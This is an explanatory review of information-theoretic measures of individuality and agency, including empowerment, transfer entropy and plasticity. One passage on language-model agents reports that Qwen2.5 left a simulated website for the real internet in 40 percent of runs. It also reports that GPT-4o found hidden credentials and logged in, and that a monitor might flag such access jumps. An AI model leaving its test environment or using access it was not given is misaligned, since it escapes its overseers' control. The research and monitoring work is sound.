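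In the model of Krakauer and colleagues, A and Â can differ, although Bourrat also argues that they are equal because conditioning on the environment removes it as a common cause. At (0, 0, 2), setting the system's state at random while the environment keeps tossing its coin gives an Â of 0, but A is 0.87. A can also be smaller than Â. For the leading one of the two wheels, A is 0 and Â is 2 bits. The two differ because finding a causal effect from observations requires averaging the outcome over the environment's states before measuring the information, whereas A measures the information within each environment state and then averages. A and Â do agree in the case that prompted the objection, since both are 0 when the system's state has no effect on its next one.

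Bourrat's other reason for preferring Â holds up. If a time step covers a period rather than an instant, the system can affect its environment within the step. Suppose a harsh climate weakens a bird this year and next, and the bird builds a nest that helps it survive into next year. To isolate the bird's effect on its own future, an observer should condition on the climate, which affects the bird in both years, but not on the nest, because the bird affects its future partly through the nest. A conditions on the whole environment, so it would discard the nest's contribution.

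Bourrat uses Â to ask when a group becomes an individual, as groups of single cells did when they became multicellular organisms. In one scenario, outside conditions first hold the cells together, and the group later becomes able to do so itself. Bourrat proposes two requirements. First, the group's Â divided by the entropy of its state must be at least as high as the same ratio was for the cells before the transition. Dividing by entropy keeps the group from scoring higher just because it has more possible states. A minimum entropy may also be necessary, since a system with very few states can easily reach a high ratio. Second, the group's Â must stay roughly constant when an experimenter changes the environment. A tornado would probably fail this requirement because it lasts only in the right weather.

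The causal measure does not solve the boundary problem because, as Bourrat concedes, it cannot distinguish an organism from half of one. Bourrat suggests accepting only the coarsest description at which Â reaches its maximum. This rule would need refining, as Bourrat says, because it would group unrelated clocks together.

The choice of states to set matters a great deal. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, constructs two rows of cells that have the same history but contain different individuals. Each cell stores two binary digits. In each row, two distant stretches hold the same pattern in their first digits, and every second digit is 0. The first row follows a rule under which nothing ever changes. The second follows a rule that keeps the first digits in place and moves each second digit one cell to the right at every step, which makes no visible difference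 because all the second digits are 0. But if an experimenter changes second digits in the left stretch, the change eventually reaches the right stretch in the second row and never does in the first.

No score calculated from the history can separate the two cases. A causal score can separate them only if the experimenter sets a second digit to 1, which never happens in the undisturbed system. Doubrovinski also proves that a list of which interventions make a difference is not enough. One rule can pass a pattern along intact while another reduces each cell's contents to a single bit, odd or even, and yet the same interventions have an effect under both rules. To tell the rules apart, an observer has to measure how much information arrives.

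Like Biehl, Doubrovinski allows the set of variables that makes up an individual to change over time. Doubrovinski's account follows a region from one moment to the next, requiring that its contents change only slightly at each step and that later regions preserve the effects of disturbing earlier ones. This handles the ship of Theseus, in which someone replaces a ship's planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old ones. Disturbing a plank of the original affects both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the old planks are in storage, disturbing either the old planks or their replacements affects only one ship, so there are two individuals.

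This definition penalizes size because any large enough region will contain the effects of a disturbance. A later region counts as a descendant only if it is connected, it is nearly as small as possible, and a short program can locate it. Even so, some worlds have no preferred individuals. Under a rule that sets each cell of a grid by whether an odd number of its four neighbours are on, all patches of the same shape are equally isolated from their surroundings. Doubrovinski suspects that a non-trivial example needs membranes that repair themselves, and leaves its construction as an open problem.

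### Is an individual an agent?

Krakauer and colleagues offer a test of individuality, although they sometimes describe the line between system and environment as one between agent and environment. Individuality and agency can each occur without the other. At (2, 0, 0), the unit has the highest organismal score in the table, but it only keeps its own state and has no effect on the environment, which is a fair coin. None of the three scores could detect such an effect, because all of them concern the system's next state and none includes E', the environment's next state. Bourrat suggests tracking how much information the system's state, when set, gives about E', which should rise as a group gains control over its surroundings, and notes that the 2020 theory has no such quantity.

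A* and A can also be 0 for something that is clearly acting. One example is a goalkeeper who always dives towards the ball, facing shots that go left or right at random. If S is the keeper's position and E is the direction of the shot, A* and A are 0 and nC is 1 bit, as for the lamp that copies coin tosses. The keeper's habit of diving towards the ball persists from shot to shot, but it never varies, so it adds nothing to A* or A.

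Some definitions of agency make individuality one condition among several. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues also requires an asymmetry, in which the agent acts on its environment in a way that the environment does not act on the agent, and norms that arise from the agent's own interests. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists individuality as one of four key properties, and argues that an observer can usually draw the individual's boundary in several plausible ways, for example by including or excluding the stick in a person's hand. A* can never be higher with the stick left out, because enlarging a system cannot lower its score.

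Krakauer and colleagues also say that an individual should have some capacity to correct errors, as organisms do when they monitor their internal states and limit deviations. This requirement might separate living things from persistent objects such as clocks and coins, but it is not part of any of the formulas, and error correction can either raise or lower A*. DNA repair raises it by preserving a sequence that differs between organisms. Temperature regulation can lower it, because if every body returns to 37 degrees within the hour, one hourly reading doesn't help predict the next. The temperature of a body that never corrected it would be more predictable from its past.

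Maxwell Ramstead, who works on a rival theory based on Karl Friston's free-energy principle, makes the related complaint in Quanta Magazine that the scores apply equally well to an organism and a hurricane and leave out how an organism maintains its own boundary. Ramstead also doubts that an organism could use such quantities to keep itself in existence.

Some researchers nevertheless treat the scores as measures of agency. Rajpal and colleagues describe their groups of species as having more "information-theoretic agency" than single species, but they measured A* per species. That result supports their claim that the groups persist together, but it doesn't show whether the groups act. *Community First Theory* (Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi, 2026) applies A* − A to living cells and presents it as a tool for locating "agency transitions". The researchers filmed 105 swimming cells of *Tetrahymena*,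 a single-celled organism, over four generations in tiny chambers. They treated each cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average of its neighbours as the environment.

Ikegami and colleagues classed a cell as information-closed if its movement was correlated with its neighbours' but A* − A did not rise above the level expected by chance. This described 1 percent of cells early in life, 27 percent in the middle and 13 percent just before division. They interpret the middle phase as a period when agency moves to the individual cell. But A* − A equals I(S';E) − nC, so a value of zero means that the transfer entropy into the cell equals the mutual information between its next state and its neighbours. Informational closure in the usual sense requires that transfer entropy to be zero. The closed class could therefore include cells that their neighbours strongly influence, as well as cells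 whose A* − A was too small to detect. The closed cells resembled their parents' movement patterns less than cells with a positive score did, but this is evidence about inheritance and leaves the question of agency open.

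## Empowerment: how much a system could change what it senses

Unlike the autonomy and individuality scores, empowerment reflects what a system can do to its surroundings, as far as the system can sense the results. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv present it as a measure of control that does not depend on a goal and applies to any body with sensors and actuators (the parts it acts with).

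Klyubin and colleagues start with utility functions, the rules that tell a machine which situations to prefer. Designers usually have to write a new one for each task. Evolution faces a similar problem, because death gives little feedback and populations are too small to try every behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that one general-purpose guide, "everything else being equal, keep your options open," might help individuals survive before they have more specific drives. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account are all valuable because each widens what the individual can do next. Players of the board game Othello likewise do better if they seek positions with many available moves.

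The number of available actions is too crude a measure of empowerment, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. A measure also has to specify which results count as different. Turning a page with the left or the right hand leaves the same page showing, but the reader feels a different hand move. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself can sense. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect the firing.

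### Actions as a message to the sensors

The definition treats a system's actions as a message that travels through the environment to the system's own sensors. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be n actions in a row and O the observation that follows the last of them. Then:

empowerment = max I(U₁, …, Uₙ; O)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible sequences of n actions, so empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to observation. It is zero when the system's actions make no difference to what it senses.

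When every sequence of actions has one certain result, the mutual information is just the entropy of the observation, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013). This entropy is highest when all reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations that the system can reach and tell apart.

Suppose a robot on an endless grid must move one square north, south, east or west at every step, and can sense its position. After one step it can be on any of four squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Two steps allow 16 sequences of moves but only nine final squares, because north then east leads to the same place as east then north, and any move followed by its opposite leads back to the start. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. In general, the robot can be on any of (n + 1)² squares after n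 steps.

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose a system can choose between left and right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The result has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.81 bits remain for an observer who knows the choice, so the empowerment is 0.19 bits. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the same figure for a channel of this kind. A system whose choice took effect only half the time, with a coin toss deciding the rest, would produce exactly the same results, which helps explain why the figure is so low for a choice that works three times in four.

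The score also depends on the system's situation and what the system knows about it. In an example from Capdepuy, an agent on a line of three positions can move left, move right or stay, and a wall blocks it at each end. In the middle it can reach three positions and has an empowerment of 1.58 bits. At either end it can reach two and has 1 bit. If it is equally likely to be at either end and can't tell which, its empowerment falls to 0.58 bits, because every action then leads to one of two positions at random. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) call such knowledge the context and show in *Keep Your Options Open* that more of it never lowers empowerment.

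A log of the system's ordinary behaviour is usually not enough to calculate empowerment, because the system may never use the best mix of actions. In their definition, Klyubin and colleagues therefore cut the link from sensors to actions and let an independent random source choose the actions. Any information about that source in the sensors must then have come through the actions. This is a state intervention on the actions. Salge and colleagues accept observed data only if there is no common cause or feedback.

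### Finding the best mix of actions

Giving every sequence of actions the same probability often underestimates the capacity. If the robot on the grid uses its 16 two-step sequences equally often, it ends back at its start a quarter of the time but two squares north only one time in 16. The mutual information is then 3 bits, below the capacity of 3.17. The gap can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent uses them all equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but its empowerment is 1 bit because it can choose between two outcomes.

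The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It needs a table of the probability of each observation o after each action sequence u. It starts by giving all sequences the same probability, and then repeats two steps. The first measures how far the results of each sequence differ from the average result:

d(u) = Σ p(o|u) log₂ [p(o|u) / p(o)]

The sum runs over all observations, and p(o) is the probability of an observation under the current mix of sequences. The second step multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(u), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This shifts probability from sequences whose results are easy to get in other ways to sequences with distinctive results. The average of d(u) is the current estimate of the capacity, and the algorithm stops when the estimate barely changes.

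For two steps on the grid, d(u) is 2 for the four sequences that return to the start, 3 for the eight that end on a diagonal square, and 4 for the four that go straight. The algorithm therefore multiplies their probabilities by 4, 8 and 16 respectively. After this single round, all nine squares are equally likely and the estimate is 3.17 bits. Noisy channels take more rounds. If one action always leads left, another always leads right, and a third leads either way at random, the estimate starts at 0.67 bits. It rises to 0.8, 0.89 and 0.94 as the algorithm lowers the probability of the random action, and it approaches 1 bit.

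The main obstacle in practice is the size of the table. Four possible moves at each of ten steps give more than a million sequences, although these lead to only 121 squares.

### An experiment with a box

In an early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues tested whether empowerment picks out interesting places that aren't specified in its formula. A simulated agent on an endless grid could move in four directions or stay where it was. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. The researchers then added a box and recalculated empowerment for every square nearby, varying whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position.

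A fixed box lowered the score of the squares around it to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocked some paths. A pushable box that the agent could sense raised the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could determine where both it and the box ended up. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, the score was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

The same formula gave sensible answers in all four versions, which supports the claim that it is general. But in a world without noise it amounts to counting reachable states, so the experiment shows only that this count matches human intuition about a box. It is not evidence that animals seek empowerment, and Salge and colleagues say that research had not yet settled whether organisms behave as if they maximised it.

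In another 2005 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to evolve sensors. An agent on a grid could stay put or move one square at a time, and a source at the centre gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent's sensor sampled the signal at up to 20 points around it and reported which point had the strongest reading. An evolutionary algorithm kept the sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment, less a small penalty for each sampling point. This criterion did not include distance or direction. Near the source, the best sensors tracked the agent's displacement from it and reached 4.32 bits, the most that 20 possible readings can carry. Far from the source, they tracked only its direction and reached 2.81 bits.

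### Acting on what happens along the way

The 2005 definition assumes that the system picks all n actions in advance and looks only at the end. Most animals and machines adjust as they go. Capdepuy extended the definition to allow this by using directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication lines with feedback. With O₁, …, Oₙ as the observations after each action, directed information adds up what the actions so far tell about each new observation, beyond what earlier observations already told:

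I(U → O) = Σ I(U₁, …, Uᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies that can respond to earlier observations.

Suppose a machine has ten buttons, only one of which rings a bell, and after the first step a light shows which one. An agent that must choose its second press before seeing the light does best by pressing a button at random. It then presses the working button one time in ten and scores 0.47 bits. An agent that can wait for the light can choose whether to ring the bell, and scores 1 bit.

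Ordinary mutual information would overstate the agent's influence here, as it does wherever there is feedback. If an agent always presses the lit button, its presses match the light perfectly, so the mutual information between its actions and observations is 3.3 bits. All of that information flows from the light to the agent, a flow that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call plasticity in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. The directed information from actions to observations is zero because the bell always rings.

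Feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel without memory, in which each result depends only on the latest action. It can help when the environment carries something over from one step to the next, as the machine does with its live button. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require far more computation, which is why most early work used action sequences chosen in advance. Both versions, with and without feedback, are still used. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents both. It builds on a later form of empowerment by Abel and colleagues, which can measure the influence of any stretch of actions on any stretch of observations.

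### Estimates for language-model agents

For an agent that browses the web or writes computer commands, no one can list every sequence of actions and its results. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore estimate a related quantity they call effective empowerment. This is the information that an agent's action carries about the state of its environment a random number of steps later, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The formula uses the actions the agent actually takes instead of maximizing over all the ways it could choose actions, so it describes the agent with its controller in place.

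Song and colleagues estimated this from text by training neural networks to pick out the observation that followed a given moment from others taken from different runs. If the networks do better when they are also given the agent's action, the action carries information about what comes next. In small text games, where the researchers could also calculate the answer by counting, the estimated and calculated values ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

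In these games, the scores rose and fell with the agents' average reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Song and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The score correlated strongly with reward (0.83 to 0.94) on three of the four kinds of site, but not on the shopping site. The pooled correlation across all models and sites was only 0.39.

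An agent can score high by influencing what happens next in ways that don't help with its task. On the simulated Reddit site, the model Qwen2.5 left for the real internet in 40 percent of its runs. It failed its tasks, but the variety of pages it reached inflated its score. In a customer-service test, smaller models made many invalid requests, received many different error messages, and scored higher than a larger model.

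Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website that the agent needed to log in to. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and typing an invalid one −0.11 bits. The true quantity can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something, without a predefined list of forbidden actions.

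Effective empowerment is a limited measure of influence, because it is zero for any agent that always takes the same action in the same state, however large that action's effect. The agents in these experiments scored above zero partly because they received many different goals, which led them to act differently from the same position. Part of their score therefore reflects the range of tasks the experimenters set.

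### The missing controller

Empowerment in the original sense has the opposite limitation, because it describes what a system could do but not how the system chooses. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The robot on the grid has a two-step empowerment of 3.17 bits whether its controller steers it to a charging point, moves it at random or has crashed and sends no commands. A car, to use Abel and colleagues' example, has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat.

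Empowerment always gives two systems with the same body and surroundings the same score, even if only one of them responds sensibly to what it senses. This is a serious gap in a test of agency, but it does not count against the purpose Klyubin and colleagues had in mind, which was to find bodies and situations that offer control.

The version by Abel and colleagues takes the maximum over a stated set of controllers, so an observer can account for the system's actual controller by restricting the set to that one. But if that controller is deterministic, the score is always zero, as it is for the agent that always presses the lit button. Past observations already fix each action, so the actions add nothing to the prediction of the next observation. The observer therefore has to choose between a maximum that describes no particular controller and a score that is zero for every deterministic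 one.

### Which variables are actions?

Because the calculation leaves out the controller, it also cannot show whether the system controls the variables that the observer has labelled as its actions. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, demonstrates the problem with a toy system whose next state is determined by an outside one-bit schedule. The system's own actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 bits if the observer treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the observer treats it as the system's action, even though the system controls nothing.

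A streetlamp on a timer is a similar case. Suppose the power company sets the timer and the lamp can sense whether it is lit. If an observer lists the timer's signal as the lamp's action, the lamp's empowerment comes out as 1 bit. The channel does have that capacity, but the power company controls its input, so the observer is wrong to credit it to the lamp. Intervening doesn't expose this mistake, because an experimenter who sets the signal at random will find that it does determine whether the lamp is lit.

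Tsiokos also tested a system with only one available action. Its state kept changing, but its empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps, because actions cannot carry information when there are no alternatives. The measure guards against mistaking movement for control, but it does not help with the schedule, which has alternatives.

In the same paper, Tsiokos requires more of an agent than positive empowerment. It must be able to stay within a safe set of states, and a coarse description of it must remain stable over time. Its actions count only if they fit within a limited budget. In one simulation, a system without enough budget for repairs did not qualify, because there was no state from which its actions could guarantee that it would stay safe. These conditions exclude things that fall apart, but a sturdy streetlamp might meet them, and an observer would still have to know who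 sets its timer to judge whether it is an agent.

One way to test whether the timer's signal is the lamp's action is to change the lamp's internal state and see whether the signal changes. It does not, so the signal is not the lamp's action, and the correct empowerment for the lamp alone is 0 bits. If an observer counts the timer as part of the system, the signal comes from inside it and the correct empowerment is 1 bit. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* likewise argues that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the observer's frame of reference.

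## Information flow in both directions between system and environment

Empowerment covers influence in one direction, from a system's actions to what it later senses. Agents also respond to their surroundings, so several researchers have measured both directions. The usual tool is transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. The transfer entropy into the system is I(S';E|S), and the transfer entropy out of it is I(E';S|E), or how much the system adds to the prediction of the environment's next state.

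Schreiber's transfer entropy can also use the whole past of both series. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) uses only the present states, and this choice can change the result. In the four-state counter, the transfer entropy from the right binary digit to the left is 1 bit with present states only but 0 with the whole past, because the left digit's own history fixes its next value.

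### Imbalance as a sign of agency

One idea is that an agent can be identified by having more information flow out of it than in. This test correctly excludes the weathervane, which takes in 0.47 bits per step from the changeable wind and sends nothing back. The 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues requires an asymmetry of this kind, and three later groups looked for one in simulated systems, each with its own measure.

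*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) used integrated information, which estimates how much a network works as a whole rather than as separate parts. The simulated network had two regions that influenced each other equally strongly, but only the "agent" region had connections to itself. With weak links between the regions, the agent region alone scored higher than the two regions together near the network's critical point, where the network's behaviour changes abruptly. With stronger links, the two regions together scored higher. The agent's boundary according to this measure therefore depended on the strength of the links.

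Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, set three conditions for agency. The system's state must not fully fix its action U, the action must affect what happens next, and forward and backward predictions must differ in uncertainty:

ΔH = H(S'|S,U) − H(S,U|S')

ΔH was about 0 for a double pendulum, which has no actions, and −0.56 for trained controllers of a simulated running robot. But the formula simplifies to H(S') − H(S,U). If the state is as uncertain after a step as before it, this equals −H(U|S), the negative of the uncertainty about the action given the state. In that case, the third condition repeats the first, and the score reflects how unpredictable the actions are, regardless of the direction of influence. Random actions that affected nothing could therefore produce a larger asymmetry than the trained controllers.

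LuValle and colleagues measured the imbalance by intervention, flipping single cells inside or outside a ten-cell stretch of their ring and tracking the effects across the boundary for 32 steps. They tested 2,000 pairs of rules, with one rule for the stretch and the other for the remaining 200 cells. Influence ran mainly outwards in 36 percent of the pairs and mainly inwards in 45 percent, and the score was zero in the rest. One pair had the most outward score possible, even though its influence was weak and disturbances left no lasting trace inside the stretch. These cells have no task, so an outward balance is poor evidence of agency. A coin flipped at every step to switch a lamp on or off also has an outward balance, since it sends out 1 bit and takes in none, but it responds to nothing.

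But a good controller may have no imbalance. The controller that reproduced a random signal in 78.8 percent of trials took in 0.53 bits about each signal, and its actions carried 0.53 bits to the outcome. Without noise, both figures would be 1 bit and the controller would always succeed.

LuValle and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the information a task of this kind requires. Suppose a controller must match an unpredictable binary signal, the signal can reach the outcome only through the controller, and the controller fails in a fraction ε of trials, with ε below one half. Then its sensor, its internal link from sensor to action and its actuator must each carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A success rate of 78.8 percent requires at least 0.25 bits at each stage. The theorem supports a test for influence in both directions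 that does not require one to exceed the other.

Information flow inside a system can also track its competence. *Quantifying the Evolutionary Self Structuring of Embodied Cognitive Networks* (2012) reports that transfer entropy between the sensors, neural networks and actuators of simulated bodies peaked when a system had learned to coordinate sensing and movement well.

### Joint influence and missed influence

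Transfer entropy also has problems. Suppose a button toggles a lamp on and off, and a fair coin decides at each step whether someone presses the button. This is the XOR rule again, so the transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is 1 bit, although neither the button nor the lamp's present state alone predicts the lamp's next state.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the same arrangement to argue that transfer entropy does not measure flow. They reserve "flow" for information whose cause lies entirely in the source's past. Here the bit comes from the button and lamp jointly, but transfer entropy attributes it to the button. Splitting the chain rule the other way would attribute it to the lamp. They trace the mistake to the common interpretation of conditional mutual information that conditioning on a variable removes its influence. Conditioning removes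 shared information but also adds synergistic information.

In another example, two fair coins are tossed repeatedly, and a lamp lights when the coins' previous tosses differed. The transfer entropy from each coin to the lamp is 0 bits, although together the coins fully determine the lamp. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the other coin, is 1 bit for each coin, even though the lamp's entropy is only 1 bit.

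These examples matter less for a test of only whether any influence crosses the boundary. In the push-button case, the button does affect the lamp, so a positive score is right. In the two-coin case, the score is wrong only if the observer leaves one coin out of the environment. With both coins in E, the transfer entropy into the lamp is 1 bit. In practice, though, an observer rarely knows everything outside a system that could affect it.

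One remedy is to remove the synergistic part of transfer entropy, as in the intrinsic transfer entropy that James, Zakirov and Crutchfield proposed in 2017. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses this measure. If it equals ordinary transfer entropy, there is no synergy. For the push-button lamp it is 0, because the button has an effect only in combination with the lamp's present state. A test of agency that used it would therefore classify the lamp as unresponsive to its button. Many sensible responses, such as eating only when hungry, also depend on the responder's state in this way, so ordinary transfer entropy suits tests of agency better. James and colleagues object to calling the improvement in prediction a flow, but not to measuring it with transfer entropy.

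Transfer entropy can also miss influence where there is no synergy. When one four-position wheel drives another, the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, because each wheel's own position already predicts its next one. An imbalance score for the pair is therefore 0, although all the influence runs one way. In a University of Sussex thesis, Thorniley doubts that any valid measure of the strength of influence exists, and recommends using information measures to test whether a causal link exists. This use also has limits, because in a chain of causes the influence may be easier to detect between the two ends than at the points in between. Thorniley found this "hidden" transfer in simulated and real robots.

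### Plasticity, the reverse of empowerment

Abel and colleagues build on directed information, which Capdepuy had used to extend empowerment to systems with feedback. James and colleagues regard directed information as essentially a sum of transfer entropies with the same flaws. Abel and colleagues apply it in both directions. From actions to observations it gives empowerment, and from observations to actions it gives plasticity, the capacity to adapt. If the system acts first at each step, its plasticity over n steps is:

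I(O → U) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Uᵢ | U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over steps i from 2 to n. Each term measures how much the observations so far improve a prediction of the next action that already uses the past actions. Plasticity is zero for a system that always does the same thing, follows a fixed schedule or bases its actions only on its earlier actions. Here both scores describe one controller in one environment. In Capdepuy's terms, they measure actual influence, whereas the maximum over controllers measures potential influence.

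In a talk in March 2026, Abel illustrated empowerment and plasticity with three musicians. The violinist's empowerment is how much her notes change what the pianist and guitarist play, and her plasticity is how much their playing changes hers. Hadi (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, also describes two experiments from the talk, in which a simple learner chose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds of a reward. The more often the learner chose at random, the lower its plasticity, which reached zero when every choice was random. A learner that started with high expectations of both options tried both and had more empowerment than one that started with low expectations and stuck to one option.

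Abel and colleagues extend directed information to any stretch of observations and any stretch of actions, so it can be used to measure how plastic a system was this morning or over the past year. To do this, they condition on what came before. For example, if a system's first action determines both its third action and the fourth observation, an observer who ignored the first action would wrongly conclude that the third influenced the observation.

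A system's plasticity can depend on the period over which it is measured. In Hadi's account, Abel gives the example of a language model, which may be highly plastic within one conversation but have zero plasticity over months if nobody updates its weights. Plasticity also depends on what the observer counts as the response. A system with a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees is plastic in its actions but not in its policy, which never changes. Abel and colleagues use actions, and note that the same formula works for policies or internal states.

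### The environment's scores and the limit on the sum

The formulas treat both a system and its environment as rules that take the history so far and give the probabilities of the next signal. Each one's actions are the other's observations, so a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, the information that flows from Alice's bets to Bob's is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity.

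The two scores also have a fixed total. James Massey and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that:

I(U₁, …, Uₙ; O₁, …, Oₙ) = I(U → O) + I(O → U)

The proof builds up the exchange one signal at a time. Each new observation adds the information that the actions so far carry about it, and each new action adds the information that the observations so far carry about it. Abel and colleagues extend this result to arbitrary stretches of time and use it to limit the sum of empowerment and plasticity. The mutual information on the left can't exceed the entropy of the actions or that of the observations. If both actions and observations are binary, each has an entropy of at most n bits over n steps, so empowerment and plasticity can't add up to more than n bits. Abel and colleagues' formula counts one step fewer, which is too low, because an environment that repeats a random binary action back to the system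 gives it 1 bit of empowerment in a single step.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the limit with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, numbered 0 to n, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The mouse has no control over the light in room 0 but can learn something new at every step, while in room n it controls the light completely and learns nothing new.

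A simplified version gives exact figures. Suppose the lever has an "on" and an "off" position. At every step the mouse sets the lever to match the light it last saw three times in four, and to the opposite position otherwise. Its long-run scores, in bits per step, are:

| Room | How often the lever decides | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | never | 0 | 0.19 |
| Middle | half the time | 0.14 | 0.14 |
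| Far right | always | 0.81 | 0 |

The mouse follows the same rule in every room. In the far-right room its plasticity is 0 because the light always shows the mouse's own last choice, so an observer who knows that choice learns nothing from the light. For either score to reach its maximum of 1 bit, the mouse must follow a different rule. A mouse that always copies the light has a plasticity of 1 bit in the far-left room, and a mouse that sets the lever by tossing a coin has an empowerment of 1 bit in the far-right room. In both cases the other score is 0.

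Abel and colleagues call the relationship between empowerment and plasticity a tension, but Abel stressed in the talk that it forces a trade-off only near the limit. In the middle room, the mouse's empowerment and plasticity add up to 0.29 bits out of a possible 1, and a different rule can raise both. If the mouse sets the lever by tossing a coin on four steps out of five and copies the light on the fifth, its empowerment rises to 0.15 and its plasticity to 0.16. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent may alternate between phases of influence and phases of adaptation. Alison Gopnik proposed at the talk that many animals shift from high plasticity when young to high empowerment as adults.

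### A two-way criterion for agency

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment both exceed zero. In a post on the paper, Abel describes a system that cannot adapt as merely "pushing" and one that cannot steer as merely absorbing. The criterion excludes the coin that switches a lamp, which has no plasticity, and the weathervane, which has no empowerment over the wind. A score based on the imbalance between the two flows would rank the coin highly. A noisy controller meets the criterion even if its two flows are equal.

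The environment's two scores are the system's two scores in reverse order, so whenever a system meets the criterion in a given environment, the environment meets it too. In the middle room, the light's circuit has an empowerment of 0.14 bits and a plasticity of 0.14 bits, exactly like the mouse. This result is acceptable in poker, where the environment is another player, but hard to accept for a lighting circuit. Testing each side with many partners does not help much, because the circuit would also pass with any other mouse that varied its lever and responded to the light.

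An imbalance score could separate the two sides when their scores differ, though it would bring back the problems with coins and good controllers. At the talk, Mandana Samiei asked whether a difference between plasticity and empowerment could show which side is the cause. Abel cautiously suggested that it might show the relative capacity of the two sides, but that directed information and causation by intervention can differ.

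A deterministic system's actual empowerment is always 0, because its past observations determine each action. It therefore always fails the criterion when tested on its actual policy, however well it controls its surroundings.

LuValle and colleagues' controller illustrates this odd result. Suppose the controller observes its sensor reading and later the outcome of its action. With its current memory, which errs in 5 percent of trials, its actual empowerment is about 0.12 bits. A perfect memory would raise its success rate from 78.8 to 82 percent but reduce its empowerment to 0.

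By the same argument, every system has a plasticity of 0 in a deterministic environment. Abel and colleagues point this out, commenting that a system has nothing to react to if its environment could not have turned out differently. The criterion therefore requires randomness in both the system and the environment when applied to the actual policies. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on memories or beliefs instead, since even a deterministic world can look random to a system that has forgotten part of its history.

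Taking the maximum over policies avoids the problem for deterministic systems. The agent that always presses the lit button, for example, has a potential empowerment of 1 bit. An observer could combine this potential empowerment with the plasticity of the actual controller. A deterministic agent in a changeable environment could then pass, and a robot whose controller has crashed would fail because it no longer responds to anything. But the environment of a deterministic agent would now fail because the agent's actions are predictable, which is not a good reason for deciding which of the two is the agent.

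Neither version of the criterion requires a connection between a system's inputs and its outputs. Suppose a box displays the room temperature, sounds a buzzer at random, and can hear the buzzer. If the display and the buzzer both count as actions, the box has plasticity through its display and empowerment through its buzzer. It therefore meets the criterion, although nothing it senses affects when it buzzes. LuValle and colleagues' theorem would not cover the box, because it applies only to controllers with an internal link from sensor to action. Abel does not present plasticity and empowerment as a full account of agency, and has agreed with Hadi that they leave out goals and internal models of the world.

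### Finding the most plastic policy

Directed information is hard to maximise because each action can depend on the whole history. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, from September 2026, makes the problem manageable for a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It uses the method of Bellman equations, which split the value of a situation into an immediate gain and the value of what follows. Leibfried and colleagues had used the same method for empowerment in 2019. The equation for plasticity is:

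V(s,u) = max E[log₂(π(u'|s,u,s') / q(u'|s,u)) + γV(s',u')]

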